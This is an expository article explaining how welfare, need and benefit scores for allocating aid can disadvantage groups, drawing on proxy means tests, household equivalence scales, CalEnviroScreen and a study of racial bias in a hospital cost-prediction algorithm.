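# Group bias in welfare, need and benefit scores used to allocate aid

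## How a welfare score decides who gets help

A welfare score is a number that estimates how well off a person or household is, or how much they would benefit from help. Governments use these scores to choose who receives cash transfers or public housing, hospitals use them to pick patients for extra care, and schools use them to find pupils who need a tutor. There is usually not enough help for everyone who could use it, so these institutions rank people by score and work down the list until the money or places run out.

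According to the World Bank's *Social Registries as Digital Platforms for Inclusive Service Delivery* (2025), 62 countries had a working social registry in 2024, meaning a shared database of households that several programmes use to choose recipients. Those registries covered 1.1 billion people. Brazil's connects 94.5 million people to more than 60 federal programmes, so a family could lose several kinds of help at once because of one wrong entry.

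An agency can check a claimed income against official records in countries where most people have formal jobs, but it has few records to use where most work is informal. The World Bank chapter *Choosing among Targeting Methods* gives this as the reason Chile invented the proxy means test around 1980. A proxy means test is a formula that predicts a household's consumption or income from visible traits such as roofing, schooling and assets. At least fifty low- and middle-income countries now use one.

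Welfare scores differ from fraud-risk scores, which agencies use to single out recipients for investigation or sanction.

### From measure to allocation

Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, simulated a proxy means test on Ethiopian data. Their set-up is close to what a real programme does:

1. Choose a measure of being badly off. They took household consumption over a year, in dollars adjusted for local prices. Income, hunger or health would also have been possible.
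2. Collect a training label, which is the value of that measure for a sample of households. Theirs came from a national survey of 2015, with complete records for 4,694 households.
3. Fit a model that predicts the label from traits an enumerator can check quickly. They used 54, among them the number of rooms, the roofing material, whether the household owns a radio or a bicycle, and the schooling of its head. The model was a lasso, a linear regression that pushes the weights of uninformative traits to zero. They fitted it on a random 75% of households, tested it on the rest, and repeated this for 100 random splits.
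4. Rank the applicants. In the field, enumerators fill in a short scorecard of traits for each household, at a typical cost of $13, and the formula turns it into predicted consumption.
5. Fund the top k. A household with traits x gets the transfer if its predicted consumption f(x) is at or below a cut-off t, and the budget fixes t. The simulated programme started from room for 5% of households, at $100 each.
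6. Evaluate, by comparing the chosen households with what the survey recorded about them.

People make judgements at each step, including the last. When Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues counted the poor households reached, a small increase in the programme's capacity helped far more than a small increase in data. When they switched to a measure that gives more weight to reaching the very poorest, the increase in data helped more over much of the range they studied.

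A group can also miss out on aid before anyone fits a model, if enumerators don't visit its households. The median registry in low- and middle-income countries covers only 21% of households. In the Ethiopian simulation, a household without a scorecard received the population average as its score. When a fifth of households have scorecards and there is only enough money to help a twentieth, the cut-off falls well below that average, so an unvisited household gets nothing, however poor it is. If the unvisited households are mostly remote or nomadic, this puts those groups at a disadvantage.

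Evaluators of proxy means tests usually report two error rates. Exclusion error is the share of people who should qualify for help but whom the score marks as not qualifying. Inclusion error is the share of those marked as qualifying who should not. *Enhancing Poverty Targeting with Spatial Machine Learning* (2025), a study of Indonesia, writes them as

exclusion error = FN / (TP + FN)  
inclusion error = FP / (TP + FP)

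where TP counts poor households scored as poor, FN poor households scored as non-poor, and FP non-poor households scored as poor. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) cites averages for a basic proxy means test across nine African countries of about 72% exclusion and 37% inclusion. That means the test missed nearly three poor households in four.

If an evaluator counts every unfunded poor household as excluded, the exclusion error depends on the budget as well as the ranking. About 33% of Ethiopian households were poor in 2015, so a programme with room for 5% of households would leave out at least 28 of every 33 poor households, an exclusion error of 85%, even with a perfect ranking. A national average can also hide large differences between groups. For example, the overall error would be 72% if it were 60% for three-fifths of the poor and 90% for the other two-fifths.

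### Need scores and benefit scores

In potential outcomes notation, Y(0) is a person's outcome without help and Y(1) is the same person's outcome with it. A need score estimates how badly off the person would be without help, Y(0), while a benefit score estimates how much help would improve their outcome, Y(1) − Y(0). In practice, the model estimates the average of either quantity over people who share the same recorded traits X, which is E[Y(0) | X] for need and E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X] for benefit.

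Suppose four people apply for a grant to buy stock for a market stall, and there is money for two. The outcome is monthly income in dollars. Amina is often too ill to trade, while Dana has a busy stall and no savings.

| Applicant | Y(0) | Y(1) | Gain | Rank by need | Rank by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina | 40 | 45 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Bela | 55 | 70 | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| Chidi | 70 | 100 | 30 | 3 | 2 |
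| Dana | 90 | 135 | 45 | 4 | 1 |

A need score funds Amina and Bela, who live in a remote district, for a total gain of $20. A benefit score instead funds Chidi and Dana, who live near the town, for a total gain of $75. The choice of score therefore determines which area gets all the money, even though every number in the table is exact.

Which ranking is better depends on how much more a dollar matters to someone poor than to someone richer. Economists often value an income y at y^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ), or log y when ρ = 1, where a higher ρ gives more weight to gains at the bottom. The grants go to Dana and Chidi at ρ = 0, where only total income counts, and also at ρ = 1. At ρ = 3, the value Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues used for Ethiopia, the order reverses. Amina's five-dollar gain is then worth the most, Bela's gain is worth 96% as much, Chidi's 79% and Dana's 52%.

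The same tension appeared in a cash transfer programme in Kenya. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, found that choosing recipients by deprivation alone was unattractive under standard welfare criteria unless the planner's preferences were extremely redistributive. Results can differ elsewhere. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, examined five randomised trials, ranging from grants for very poor families in India to class sizes in Tennessee. In most of them, people who were worse off to begin with gained more on average. But gains varied widely among people with the same starting position, so need predicted benefit only loosely.

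Most agencies rank on need anyway, and Sharma and Wilder give a practical reason. An agency can often estimate Y(0) from records it already holds, but credibly estimating a gain takes a randomised trial or something close to one. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that putting the neediest first may also fit ordinary moral ideas of need and desert, though it can reduce total benefit.

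Even Y(0) is hard to estimate, because nobody observes both outcomes for the same person. Past records contain Y(1) for people who got help and Y(0) for people who did not, so a model fitted to all the records estimates a mixture of the two. Suppose 60% of one group would lose their homes without support and 20% would with it, and half of the group received support in the past. The recorded rate of home loss is then 40%. In a second group, 50% would lose their homes without support and nobody received any, so the recorded rate is 50%. The model ranks the second group as needier, although more of the first group would lose their homes without support.

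*Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem in the screening of calls to a child-welfare hotline. It proposes fitting the model on cases where the agency did not step in. This works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the agency's decision and the outcome, which no one can test from the records. The paper also warns that checking a score against what happened repeats the mistake, because a correct need score will look wrong for the people whom past help worked for.

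### Where a gap between groups comes from

If the average score of one group differs from that of another, the difference has several possible origins. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, split it into three parts: a real difference, a difference in how well the label captures the truth, and a difference in the model's errors. Dietrich, Malerba and Gassmann (2024), in *Predicting social assistance beneficiaries*, adapted the split to proxy means tests and added a part for the passage of time. The parts add up:

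gap in average score = base-rate difference + label bias + instability + estimation error

The following hypothetical example assigns a size to each part. A programme scores herding and farming households by their predicted monthly consumption and helps those with low scores.

- Base-rate difference is a real difference between the groups in the average level of the thing measured. Herders consume $60 a month and farmers $62, so this part is −2.
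- Label bias arises when the training label departs from the truth by different amounts in different groups. The survey values the milk that herders drink at town prices and overstates their consumption by $4. It misses some of what farmers grow and understates theirs by $1. This part is +5.
- Instability arises when circumstances have changed since the survey, and changed more for one group. A drought has since cut herders' consumption by $3 and left farmers' alone, which adds +3.
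- Estimation error is the model's own failure to reproduce the label, and it becomes unequal prediction error when it is larger for one group or runs in a different direction. Here the model overshoots for herders by $1 and is right on average for farmers: +1.

Herders score $68 on average and farmers $61, a gap of $7, so herders as a group get lower priority for aid even though they are poorer. In surveys from Tanzania and Malawi, Dietrich and colleagues found that label bias and instability disadvantaged smaller households.

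Dietrich and colleagues express the base-rate difference in terms of reported consumption, while Rambachan and colleagues use the true outcome. Using the true outcome is safer because survey errors in reported consumption can look like a real difference between groups.

Rambachan and colleagues observe that better data and models can shrink the measurement and estimation parts, but the base-rate difference comes from social and economic conditions, and changing it requires policy that addresses those conditions. The base-rate difference can still be harmful. If the stallholders in the remote district gain little from a grant because no road reaches their market, the low gain is real, and they will miss out on aid allocated by a benefit score every year until someone builds the road.

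All four parts of the decomposition take the choice of measure as given, so none of them isolates measure bias. This is a disadvantage that comes from what the score is defined to measure, and it remains even when the measurement is perfect. For example, replacing income with gain in the table of applicants moves the advantage from one district to the other, with no label bias, drift or estimation error. Similarly, the Ethiopian model predicted total household consumption, so a couple and a family of eight with the same total consumption got the same label. Dividing by the number of people would put the family far ahead in the queue. In the decomposition, measure bias appears as a base-rate difference, which makes it look like a fact about the groups.

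Rambachan and colleagues note that data scientists often choose the outcome to predict, and do so for convenience. They also show that it can be hard to tell whether the problem is the label or the measure. Some American hospitals, for example, choose patients for extra care by predicted medical cost. Cost is a faulty label if the aim is to find the sickest patients, but if the hospital wants to protect its finances, cost is the right label and the disagreement is about that aim.

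### Accuracy, bias and unfairness

A score is accurate if its predictions are close to the label, usually on average over everyone, and unbiased between groups if its errors do not systematically disadvantage one of them. Suppose a model has an average error of $2 for 900 farming households and overstates the consumption of 100 herding households by $12. Its average error over all the households is $3, but it is biased against the herders. A second model that is off by $4 for every household, too high as often as too low in each group, is less accurate but does not have this bias. A score can also be unbiased between groups and still fail to identify the poor within them. If it assigns every household the average of its own group, the errors cancel out in both groups, but poor and rich herders get the same score.

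Accuracy also depends on the label. If the survey overstates what herders consume, a model that reproduces the survey perfectly gets full marks.

"Unbiased" has several statistical meanings, and they conflict. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that three reasonable conditions cannot all hold outside special cases. Let the score be the probability that a household is poor. Calibration requires that, in each group, 30% of the households with a score of 30% are in fact poor, and likewise for every other score. The other conditions are that poor households have the same average score, a, in both groups, and that non-poor households have the same average score, b, in both. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its poverty rate p, so

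p·a + (1 − p)·b = p, which rearranges to b / (1 − a) = p / (1 − p).

If a and b are the same in both groups, p must be too. The only exception is a perfect score, with a = 1 and b = 0. So whenever two groups have different poverty rates and the predictions are imperfect, the score will fail at least one reasonable test of fairness.

Statistics can't settle which test should count. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) goes further and argues that no purely statistical criterion can establish that a score was unfair to someone because of their group. Establishing that requires social and technical facts about why the system served that person badly.

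A standard from outside the score is needed even when every estimate is right. Hu and Chen (2019) prove in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* that any allocation is the best possible one under some set of welfare weights, where a welfare weight is how much a unit of gain to one person counts relative to the same gain to another. The weights that would justify a decision can therefore be worked out. Funding Amina ahead of Dana maximises the weighted total only if a dollar gained by Amina counts at least nine times as much as a dollar gained by Dana. Funding Dana first is consistent with counting the two dollars equally. The table doesn't show whether nine is too high. Someone who calls either result unfair to a district has to say what should be equal across districts, which is the question Amartya Sen asked of theories of fairness in 1979. Giving each district one grant would equalise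 the number of grants, while bringing incomes closer together would mean funding Amina and Bela.

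## Measures of need that favour some groups even without error

Even an agency that knows exactly what every household consumes has to choose a rule for comparing households of different sizes, and that choice can determine who gets help.

If a widow living alone consumes $100 a month and a family of five consumes $400, the family is poorer per head, at $80. But people who live together share a roof, a stove and a lamp, so five people don't need five times as much as one. An equivalence scale adjusts household consumption for the number and kind of people who live on it. One common scale divides by the square root of household size, which is about 2.24 for five people. On that scale the family has $179 and the widow is poorer.

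### Household size

Both rules are cases of one formula, where x is total consumption and n is the number of people:

adjusted consumption = x / n^θ

Setting θ = 1 assumes that household members share nothing, and setting θ = 0 assumes that an extra person adds no costs. The square-root rule sets θ = 0.5. The widow and the family tie when 400 / 5^θ = 100, which gives θ = ln 4 / ln 5, or about 0.86. The family is ahead of the widow in the queue when θ is above that value and behind her when it is below.

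Very little sharing is enough to get below 0.86. Lanjouw and Ravallion (1994), in *Poverty and Household Size*, split a budget into a fraction p for things only one person can use, such as food, and a remainder for things everyone can use at once, such as a water tap. In a household of n people with budget x, each member then enjoys p·x/n + (1 − p)·x. For the family of five this is 80p + 400(1 − p), which is more than the widow's 100 if p is below about 0.94. The widow is therefore poorer if the family spends more than about 6% of its budget on things that everyone shares fully.

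The comparison also depends on how much children need. *Identifying the Poor* (Jolliffe and Tetteh-Baah, 2022) describes a broader scale that counts each child as a fraction c of an adult and divides by (adults + c × children)^θ. If the family has two adults and three children and shares nothing (θ = 1), the widow is still poorer whenever a child needs less than two-thirds as much as an adult.

To count the world's extreme poor, the World Bank divides each household's resources by the number of people in it, a method its defenders call simple and transparent. Using surveys from 162 countries, Jolliffe and Tetteh-Baah divided by the square root of household size instead, and raised the poverty line from $1.90 to $4.47 a day to keep the number of poor people at 683 million. The poverty status of 270 million people changed, with half dropping out of the count and half joining it. Most of this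 change is not visible in regional totals. In sub-Saharan Africa, the poverty rate moved only from 41.2% to 39.0%, but 68 million people stopped counting as poor and 43 million started. Changing the rule in an aid programme with a fixed number of places would similarly admit some people and exclude others.

In Pakistan, the choice of θ determined whether large or small households were poorer. Lanjouw and Ravallion used a 1991 survey of 4,763 households, averaging 7.4 members. At θ = 1, the poverty rate generally rose with household size. At about 0.6, poverty was unrelated to household size, and at 0.4, smaller households tended to be poor. They also proved that, for a broad class of poverty measures, the ranking of large and small households reverses at exactly one value of θ if the large households consume more in total and are large enough.

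Because household size differs between social groups, a rule about size can also favour one sex. About a fifth of people in sub-Saharan Africa live in households headed by women, which tend to be small. Brown and van de Walle (2020), in *Headship and Poverty in Africa*, found that these households were less poor than male-headed ones across the region when poverty was measured per head, though they were poorer in Southern Africa. Even a modest allowance for what larger households save by sharing made female-headed households poorer on average in East and Central Africa too, and left them much less of an advantage in West Africa. Poverty also varied with the woman's marital status. Households headed by married women, some of whom receive money from a husband working elsewhere, had lower poverty rates than those headed by married men. The other 80% of female heads were mostly widowed, divorced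 or separated, and their households were poorer than male-headed ones.

A proxy means test trained on consumption per head learns any pattern created by dividing a household's consumption by its size. In the Tanzanian survey that Dietrich and colleagues studied, 28% of households with up to five members were poor by this measure, compared with 59% of larger households. Even if consumption were recorded without error, part of this difference would come from the choice to divide by household size.

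### Women and children inside the household

Every equivalence scale gives every member of a household the same figure. As IZA World of Labor's *Measuring poverty within the household* explains, per-head measures assume that members share equally. Suppose the father in the family of five consumes $120 and the other four consume $70 each. The total is still $400, and an exact survey would record it. But if the agency uses the square-root rule, the whole family ranks as better off than the widow, including four people who each consume less than she does, even allowing for $25 of shared goods each.

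Researchers need a measure taken from the person to see how often a household score misses deprived individuals. *Most of Africa's Nutritionally Deprived Women and Children are Not Found in Poor Households* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2019) used body measurements to compare the nutritional status of women and children in sub-Saharan Africa with the wealth and consumption of their households. About three-quarters of underweight women and undernourished children lived outside the poorest 20% of households, and about half outside the poorest 40%.

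If undernourishment were unrelated to household wealth, those shares would be roughly 80% and 60%. Ranking households by wealth therefore reaches only slightly more undernourished people than a lottery would if the programme covers a fifth of households, and somewhat more if it covers two-fifths.

Unequal sharing within households is only part of the explanation. Children in households with enough food can lose weight because of diarrhoea or malaria, and a cash transfer may do little for them. The result is therefore stronger evidence about household scores than about how households share food. A programme meant to reach undernourished women and children will miss many of them even if it selects households using a perfect measure of consumption.

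### The extra costs of disability

Disabled people often need more money than others to reach the same standard of living, because they pay for equipment, taxis, carers or extra heating. Household surveys usually count these payments as consumption. Suppose a man who lives alone consumes $120 a month, including $25 for medicine and transport to a clinic. He ranks as better off than a widow who consumes $100 and has no such costs, although he has only $95 for everything else.

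Researchers can't simply add up such payments, because many disabled people go without things they need. Zaidi and Burchardt (2005), in *Comparing Incomes When Needs Differ*, instead asked how much more income a disabled person in Britain would need to live as well as a similar person without a disability. The method uses a separate indicator of living standards, such as savings or ownership of household goods. If that indicator S follows

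S = a·ln(income) − b·D + other characteristics,

where D is 1 for a household with a disabled member and 0 otherwise, then the disabled household needs e^(b/a) times the income to reach the same S. They found that the extra costs were substantial and rose with the severity of the disability. Unadjusted incomes therefore understated how many disabled people were poor.

Using the same approach, Morris, McGarity and colleagues (2022) found in *The Extra Costs Associated With Living With a Disability in the United States* that a household containing an adult whose disability limited their work needed 28% more income on average, or $17,690 a year at the median income. If the man in the example needs 28% more than the widow, his $120 gives him the standard of living she would get from about $94. A programme that ignores the difference would rank her as needier even though he is worse off.

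These estimates depend on the indicator used. A blind person may own no television because it is of little use, and the method would count this as a sign of poverty. Conversely, where nobody sells wheelchairs or hearing aids, disabled people can't spend money on them, so the estimated extra cost may be small even though their unmet need is large. An average of 28% also hides differences between conditions such as a bad back and paralysis. Still, making no adjustment amounts to assuming an extra cost of 0%, which the British and American evidence contradicts.

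### Self-reported wellbeing

An agency could avoid choosing a scale by asking people how well they are doing. Amartya Sen objected that people deprived for a long time may lower their expectations and report little dissatisfaction. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he gave an example from Singur, near Calcutta, where officials surveyed health in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Of the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows. Sen argued that the women's position was worse, and that they had come to see their condition as normal.

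If everyone in Singur answered honestly, a ranking of need by how healthy people felt would put widowers far ahead of widows, even if those feelings were measured without error. Widows would be disadvantaged because need was defined by feelings. Economists and philosophers call the adjustment of people's feelings to their circumstances adaptation, or adaptive preferences when it also changes what people want.

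In one reply, *"Bargaining" and Gender Relations* (1997), Bina Agarwal argued that women who comply with an unequal arrangement may understand their own interests but lack alternatives. A widow who depends on her in-laws has good reason not to complain to an interviewer. This changes the diagnosis, because her answer is then a bad measure of how she feels, but it doesn't help her in the ranking.

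The other reply is empirical. Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, followed almost 54,000 people in Germany between 1985 and 2012. Life satisfaction fell when people became poor, and there was little sign that it recovered while they stayed poor. So people don't generally get used to poverty, at least in a rich country over the periods a panel survey can cover. This finding is harder to apply to people who have been poor since birth, because they have no earlier, better period to compare with. And even if adaptation is modest on average, a score can be unfair between groups if one adapts more than another.

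### Neighbourhood indices

Many programmes give money to places instead of households, and rank the places by an index that combines several indicators. Even if every indicator is accurate, the choice of indicators and the way they are combined determine which neighbourhoods qualify.

California's CalEnviroScreen ranks census tracts, which are neighbourhoods of a few thousand people, by pollution and by how vulnerable their residents are to it. The state uses the ranking to designate "disadvantaged communities", for which it reserves a quarter of the proceeds from its carbon-trading programme. Version 4.0, from 2021, calculated the score as follows:

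1. Convert each of 21 indicators to a percentile rank among all tracts.
2. Average the ranks within four groups: pollution exposures, environmental effects such as nearby waste sites, health, and socioeconomic factors.
3. Combine the first two groups into a pollution score, with half weight on environmental effects, and the last two into a population score.
4. Multiply the two scores. The top 25% of tracts qualify.

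Huynh, Chin and colleagues (2023), in *Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool*, rebuilt this calculation and varied it. In their example of the effect of multiplying the two scores, a tract with a pollution score of 9.2 and a population score of 4.3 gets 39.56 and misses the cut-off, while one with 6.5 and 6.1 gets 39.65 and makes it. If the state averaged the scores instead, the first tract would rank higher, with 6.75 against 6.3. Percentile ranks also matter because they shrink differences at the extremes. The step from the 80th to the 99th percentile was typically 2.6 standard deviations, over four times the step from the 60th to the 80th, but the index treats the two steps as almost equal.

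Across the plausible versions that Huynh and colleagues tried, 16.1% of all tracts could gain or lose designation, which is a large share when only 25% qualify. They compared tracts just above and just below the cut-off and estimated that designation raised a tract's funding by 104% (95% confidence interval 62% to 145%). The increase totalled about $2.08 billion over four years. The published version, *Mitigating Allocative Tradeoffs and Harms in an Environmental Justice Data Tool* (2024), also reports this result.

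The changes did not fall evenly on different groups:

- Adding chronic kidney disease or cancer to the health indicators cost tracts with large Black populations their designation. Both are reasonable things to include. But the existing list gave a third of its weight to low birth weight, which affects Black infants especially often, and each new indicator diluted it.
- Version 4.0 measured breathing problems by emergency-room visits for asthma. Using survey data on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting lung disease, brought in more tracts where at least 30% of residents were born abroad. Immigrants tend to use emergency rooms less, so part of this gap comes from using visits as a stand-in for illness.
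- A version with several of these changes at once favoured tracts with more people of colour living in poverty, but reduced designation among people of colour overall.

The last of these results makes it hard to call either version the fair one. Someone could also use the flexibility to favour a political party. By adjusting the weights, health indicators and methods, Huynh and colleagues could increase the number of designated tracts in one party's districts by up to 39% or cut it by up to 34%.

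California's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) released CalEnviroScreen 5.0 in July 2026, with new indicators for diabetes and for small sources of toxic air pollution. OEHHA's *Responses to Major Comments on the CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Draft* (2026) reports that 183 tracts, about 2% of the state's tracts, moved by more than 30 percentile points. Only 38 of these had previously scored above the 75th percentile, and most of the falls among those 38 came from redrawn tract boundaries.

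Residents of Bayview-Hunters Point, a historically polluted part of San Francisco, objected to one of the largest falls. Part of the fall came from two omissions in the draft, which OEHHA corrected: a producer of hazardous waste and diesel emissions from construction equipment. But the tract's population had also doubled since version 4.0, and OEHHA thought richer people had probably moved into new housing there. Their arrival lowers the tract's average vulnerability without improving conditions for existing residents. The father's $120 in the family of five showed the same problem within a household.

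The Area Deprivation Index, which researchers at the University of Wisconsin publish for small neighbourhoods across the United States, is disputed because of how it handles the units of its indicators. The index combines 17 census measures, including income, schooling, unemployment and home values. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, has used it to adjust payments to some groups of doctors and hospitals. Hannan, Wu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index for Measuring Socioeconomic Status* that home values dominate the index. Petterson (2023), in *Deciphering the Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index*, traced this to adding the measures without first putting them on a common scale. If two neighbourhoods differ by $300,000 in median home value and by 30 percentage points in poverty, the difference in home value far outweighs the difference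 in poverty when the raw numbers are added with similar weights.

Poor neighbourhoods in expensive cities such as New York therefore look advantaged. Home values may be a fair sign of wealth for homeowners, but for tenants high values mostly mean higher rent. The index does predict some health outcomes. Kind, Jencks and colleagues (2014), in *Neighborhood Socioeconomic Disadvantage and 30-Day Rehospitalization*, found that 22% to 27% of Medicare patients from the most deprived 15% of neighbourhoods returned to hospital within a month, against 21% elsewhere. But this national pattern can hold even if the index understates the need of poor tenants in a few expensive cities.

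### Biases or disagreements about aims?

One could argue that these cases involve political choices rather than bias. An agency that cares most about feeding children will choose a high θ, and one that cares most about old people who live alone will choose a low one. California's process gives this view some support. *Encoding Justice with Data* reports that workshops and public comments influenced which indicators went into CalEnviroScreen and how its scores were interpreted.

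The reply is right about some of the choices. Whether a lung disease matters more than low birth weight is partly a question of values, and a group that ranks lower after an openly made decision on that question can't point to a mistake. Measure bias puts a group at a disadvantage, but showing that this is unjust requires a further argument.

But several of the choices don't reflect a policy goal. Switching from percentile ranks to standard deviations changed the designation of 5.3% of California's tracts, yet it is hard to think of a goal that would favour one over the other. The same is true of adding dollars to percentages. When a group loses money because of a technical convention, it is odd to tell its members that they disagree with the agency's goals.

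Other choices rest on factual assumptions. Dividing by household size implies that people save nothing by living together, and leaving out disability implies that it adds no costs. If a programme's stated purpose is to help people with the lowest living standards, these assumptions are wrong by its own standard, and they understate the relative need of small households and disabled people.

A measure can also suit one aim and then be used for another. Funding allocated using CalEnviroScreen pays for affordable housing, farm subsidies and public transport as well as pollution control. It isn't obvious that nearby waste sites should help decide where to build affordable homes. When Huynh and colleagues removed one of the four groups of indicators at a time, between 7.4% and 16.9% of tracts changed designation. OEHHA acknowledges that it did not design the tool for every programme or funding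 decision.

Most measures of need mix facts and values. For household size, the factual part is how much household members share, and researchers have tried to estimate this from what families buy and how their children grow.

### What outside evidence can settle

The oldest method compares households by the share of their budget they spend on food. Poorer households usually spend a larger share, so the method treats two households with the same food share as equally well off. Lanjouw and Ravallion looked for the value of θ at which household size no longer helped to predict the food share after accounting for x / n^θ. In Pakistan it was about 0.6, almost exactly the value at which the link between household size and poverty vanished. For a household of average size, 0.6 implies that about 20% of the budget is spent on fully shared goods, which they thought was high for poor families.

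Spending data can't establish how much households gain from living together. Lanjouw and Ravallion showed that a different account of household costs, in which the benefit of sharing depends on how well off the household is, produces exactly the same food spending, so data on food shares can't distinguish the two accounts. Unequal sharing within a household can also produce the same purchases as a difference in needs. And if large families get discounts for buying in bulk, the food-share method can overstate how much they gain from living together.

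*Economies of Scale* sets out another test. If people in larger households save money by sharing, they should be better off than people in small households with the same resources per head. Larger poor households, which are short of food, should then spend some of the savings on eating more. Surveys in both rich and poor countries have tended to show the opposite, with food spending per head falling as households grow. Economists have not agreed on why. Until they do, these findings are a reason to doubt any precise value of θ. They are only a weak reason to return to θ = 1, since people in a household plainly do share houses and water taps.

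Child growth gives more direct evidence about children's welfare. Lanjouw and Ravallion checked whether household size still predicted poor growth after they had adjusted consumption with θ = 0.59. It did not predict wasting (low weight for height, which reflects recent hunger or illness), so the adjustment was adequate for that measure. For severe stunting (very low height for age, which reflects years of poor nutrition), the evidence favoured a θ near 1. When they judged adults' welfare by non-food spending, the implied θ was only about 0.1. The stunting value makes the family of five needier than the widow, at $80 against her $100, while the adult value makes the widow much needier, at $100 against the family's $341.

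These results are compatible because they concern different people and different kinds of deprivation. There is a reason to use something close to per-head consumption in a nutrition programme for small children in a place like Pakistan, but not in a pension for old people living alone. Even the growth evidence needs careful interpretation, since crowding and infection can stunt children in large families and have little to do with how well the household can live on its money.

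Jolliffe and Tetteh-Baah used a wider set of checks in eight countries, home to about two-thirds of the extreme poor in their data. They tested which poverty measure was more closely associated with schooling, literacy, assets, farm work, electricity, piped water and sanitation, after removing the effect of household size from each. The square-root measure did better, which counts against the per-head rule as a general guide to household circumstances. But none of these checks can show whether the youngest child gets enough to eat. A whole household has or lacks electricity and piped water together, and the checks on schooling concerned the household head.

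Direct measures of hunger and growth can therefore show when a household score misses the people a programme is meant to help, but they can't determine the programme's purpose. If the family's children are stunted and the widow is skipping meals, an agency with one grant still has to decide whom to help first.

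## Training a model on a stand-in for need

Even after an agency has defined need, it usually has no recorded examples of it to train a model on. Hospitals record diagnoses and bills, but not how ill each patient is. A household survey records only what one person remembered about the family's meals. Developers therefore train the model on a recorded quantity that tends to rise with need, and treat the model's predictions as predictions of need.

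In the example of the herders and farmers, training on a stand-in for need led to label bias because the survey overstated what herders consumed. Training on medical bills can also cause label bias. Suppose a hospital wants to give extra nursing support to the patients with the most chronic conditions, and trains a model to predict next year's medical bills. Patients who live nearby are billed $3,000 per condition, while those who live far away are billed $2,000 because they miss appointments. Even if the model predicts every bill exactly, a cut-off of $12,000 gives support to nearby patients with four conditions, while distant patients need six to qualify.

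In general, let the label be L = N + D, where N is need and D is the departure from it. A perfect model gives everyone a score equal to L. Among people in group g with score s, average need is then

E[N | L = s, g] = s − E[D | L = s, g].

If D is three points lower on average in one group at that score, that group's members are on average three points needier than other people with the same score. A better model can't close this gap, because the formula already assumes a perfect model.

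### Medical costs as a stand-in for illness

The best-known case is a commercial score that American hospitals use to choose patients for care management, which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) uses one such tool's scores, along with bills, diagnoses and test results, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

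The model used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among white patients. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure than white patients with the same score. The difference in results on the usual blood test for diabetes was large enough to imply a 30% difference in mortality.

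The reason was that Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of cover can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest barriers such as transport and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and differences in how doctors treat Black patients, but they couldn't separate these causes with their data.

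Average costs and scores did not reveal the problem. On average, Black patients cost more than white patients ($8,442 a year against $7,540) and had slightly higher scores. But they had 58% more chronic conditions, so their scores should have been much higher.

Comparing the model's predictions with what happened, the usual check, also failed to reveal the bias. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The score was therefore well calibrated for cost in both groups. But because Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, an accurate prediction of cost had to understate how ill they were.

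Black patients were sicker on average, so regression to the mean could explain some of the difference in illness at equal scores, but it can't explain their lower costs at equal illness, because on its own it would make those costs higher.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated how many more Black patients the programme would reach if it selected on illness. They replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and white patients at that cutoff were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have in the year being predicted, which a hospital can't know when it enrols them.

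The other estimate is closer to what a hospital could do. They trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label, and looked at the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
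| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model best predicts the label it was trained on, but the differences in performance are modest compared with the near doubling of the Black share. Even a hospital that mainly wants to save money has a reason to avoid total cost as the label. Care management works by preventing medical crises and increases spending on primary care, so avoidable cost is closer than total cost to what the hospital could save.

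Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have made it 26.9%. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients, found the same bias, and began working with the researchers on a different label.

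### Diagnoses as a stand-in for disease

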